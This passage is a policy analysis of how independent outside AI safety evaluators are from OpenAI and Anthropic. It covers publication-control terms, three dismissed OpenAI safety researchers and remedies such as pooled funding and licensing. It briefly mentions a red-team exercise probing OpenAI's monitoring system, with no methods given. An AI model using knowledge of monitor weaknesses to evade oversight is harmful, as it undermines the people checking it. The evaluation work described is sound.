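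The unusually candid footnote shows how much depended on OpenAI's restraint. Lawyers can check a draft for trade secrets, but a communications team normally protects a company's reputation. METR had been similarly cautious about its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, saying in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not audited either model.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence." In October, Reuters reported that both companies had still been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as October 5. It cited two people familiar with the talks, who said the companies feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. The companies had also discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators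 and barring those evaluators from working at another lab at the same time.

Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it would keep the right to approve reports by new evaluators. New evaluators therefore have a reason to be agreeable in their first reports, because better terms may depend on them. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It normally redacts confidential information, and it lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

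More than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for evaluators to control their own findings and for protection against retaliation. On October 14, METR then proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that assessments disclose redactions and limits on access, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day and gave up any veto over METR's findings.

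### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside assessors learn a great deal from a company's staff, who can explain a strange entry in a log or mention a test that went badly. Suppose three employees know that their company left out a worrying result, and each independently has a 50% chance of telling an assessor. The assessor then has an 88% chance of hearing about it. If fear of dismissal cuts each employee's chance of speaking to 10%, the assessor's chance falls to 27%, even with the same contract and access.

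Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

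KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives the other two accounts. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations." He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her over access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

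OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A research leader wrote in a memo to staff that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" but was not more specific, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). METR declined to comment.

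Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true, since someone could break a confidentiality rule while giving evaluators information they needed. OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying little about former employees. But the effect on other staff depends on what they believe happened. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, so this is weaker evidence than a confidential staff survey would be.

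*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that the three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership asking it to keep its promise to embed outside assessors and to clarify how employees may work with safety organizations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Clear rules would help whichever account is right, because staff could talk to an assessor without guessing what might get them fired.

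Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR, but OpenAI didn't end the relationship. On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system, according to METR's *Updates*. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, including METR.

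Under those agreements, OpenAI still often decides which of its staff the assessors can talk to. Apollo's assessors can talk to staff whom OpenAI selects, and Transluce can talk to researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI also often approves the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to read its criticism carefully, but the article takes most of these terms from the organizations' own announcements.

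Apollo's terms on publication are better. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information but not merely unfavorable findings, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. However, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo can't publish anything based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from having one employee's mistaken remark published. But if an employee's account were the only evidence of a problem, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

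### Remedies

Most proposed remedies would weaken one or two of the company's powers over the assessor and leave the others in place.

| Remedy | Choice of assessor | Payment | Control over publication | Future access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled or public funding | Helps only if the fund also chooses | Helps | No effect | No effect |
| Assignment by a third body | Helps | No effect | No effect | Helps if the company must accept whoever the body sends |
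| Accreditation and oversight | Excludes unqualified assessors | Gives the assessor something to lose by pleasing the client | Could require minimum rights | No effect |
| Cooling-off periods | No effect | Reduce the pull of a past or future job | No effect | No effect |
| Legal protection for staff and researchers | No effect | No effect | Protects some disclosures | Helps those who test without permission |

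Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the first contributors. An assessor would then not lose income by offending one company. But the forum is the companies' own industry body, so an assessor could still lose income by offending all of them, unless outsiders ran the fund. Government money avoids that problem but may bring political pressure. The amounts are manageable either way, at no more than about $26 million for AAL-1 audits of all 44 of the year's releases, but training more people to do the work will take longer than raising the money.

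A government could also choose or license the assessors. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would have the government license independent verification organizations. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom and helped draft some of the bill's language, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff." Licensing alone wouldn't solve this, because if companies can choose among the licensed organizations, the most lenient may still get the most work. A licensing body could instead assign assessors and let companies object for stated reasons, such as an assessor's work for a rival.

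After Enron, the US still let companies choose and pay their financial auditors, but barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The PCAOB, an oversight board funded mainly by fees from public companies, inspects the auditors' work and can punish them. This discourages auditors from going along with a dishonest client, provided the board notices in time. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. Germany also had an auditor oversight body, but it did not punish EY until 2023. California's planned registry of AI auditors has a similar limit, because an auditor would be removed only after the damage was done.

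Cooling-off periods are hard to apply in a field this small. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, according to Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026). He knows Anthropic's systems far better than most assessors could, but he may find it awkward to criticize former colleagues or want to prove his independence from them. A one-year ban on all evaluation work would waste scarce knowledge. If he were barred only from assessing Anthropic, he couldn't use his knowledge where it is most useful, but he could still assess other companies and tell colleagues where to look.

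Personal ties raise similar problems. Mother Jones notes that METR's Ajeya Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. US accounting rules bar anyone from working on a company's audit if their spouse is one of its directors, though the marriage is not evidence that either of them has acted improperly. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

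Some places give staff legal protection, but it is poorly suited to staff who talk to assessors. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to private assessors. An employee who explained an ordinary log to METR probably wouldn't be protected anyway, because that isn't a report of a serious danger or a violation. Lawmakers could close much of this gap by protecting staff who answer questions from an assessor the company has given access.

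People who test models without a company's permission need a different kind of protection. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers, or close their accounts, for testing products in good faith. These researchers depend least on the company, but they usually see only the public product.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard is the quickest remedy to adopt because it needs no legislation. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. METR contributed to it, according to its *Careers* page. If all evaluators insisted on the same minimum, companies would find it harder to play them off against one another. But the standard is voluntary, and a company that dislikes it can hire an evaluator who doesn't follow it. The standard would have more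 force if governments, insurers or large customers refused assessments that fell short of it.

### The case for staying close

Some defenders of the present arrangements argue that too much independence would make assessments worse. METR calls its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol an excellent step forward and supports trying out methods without the "additional friction" of formal oversight. Some evidence supports this view. Anthropic told METR privately about faults in its SHADE-Arena experiments, and OpenAI invited investigators back twice when they found gaps in its data. A company that expected every disclosure to bring a penalty might share only what the law required. Independent audits can also be narrow. New York City requires independent auditors for its bias audits, but they need only calculate selection rates.

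Suppose an assessor close to the company would find 70% of false claims, while one at arm's length would find 40% and report all of them. The close assessor would still report more false claims unless it withheld more than about 43% of what it found. Nobody has measured either the detection rates or how often assessors withhold findings, and withholding is especially hard to measure when the company controls publication.

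An assessor needs to work closely with a company's staff to understand its systems. This is a much stronger argument for giving the assessor access than for letting the company choose it, pay it or approve its reports, since close work doesn't require the company's money or permission to publish. Bank examiners, for example, work inside large banks while answering to a regulator. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is already partly independent, since METR won't take the company's money and Anthropic can't veto its findings. But Anthropic still chose METR, and as Mother Jones points out, company policy determines whether groups like it have access at all.
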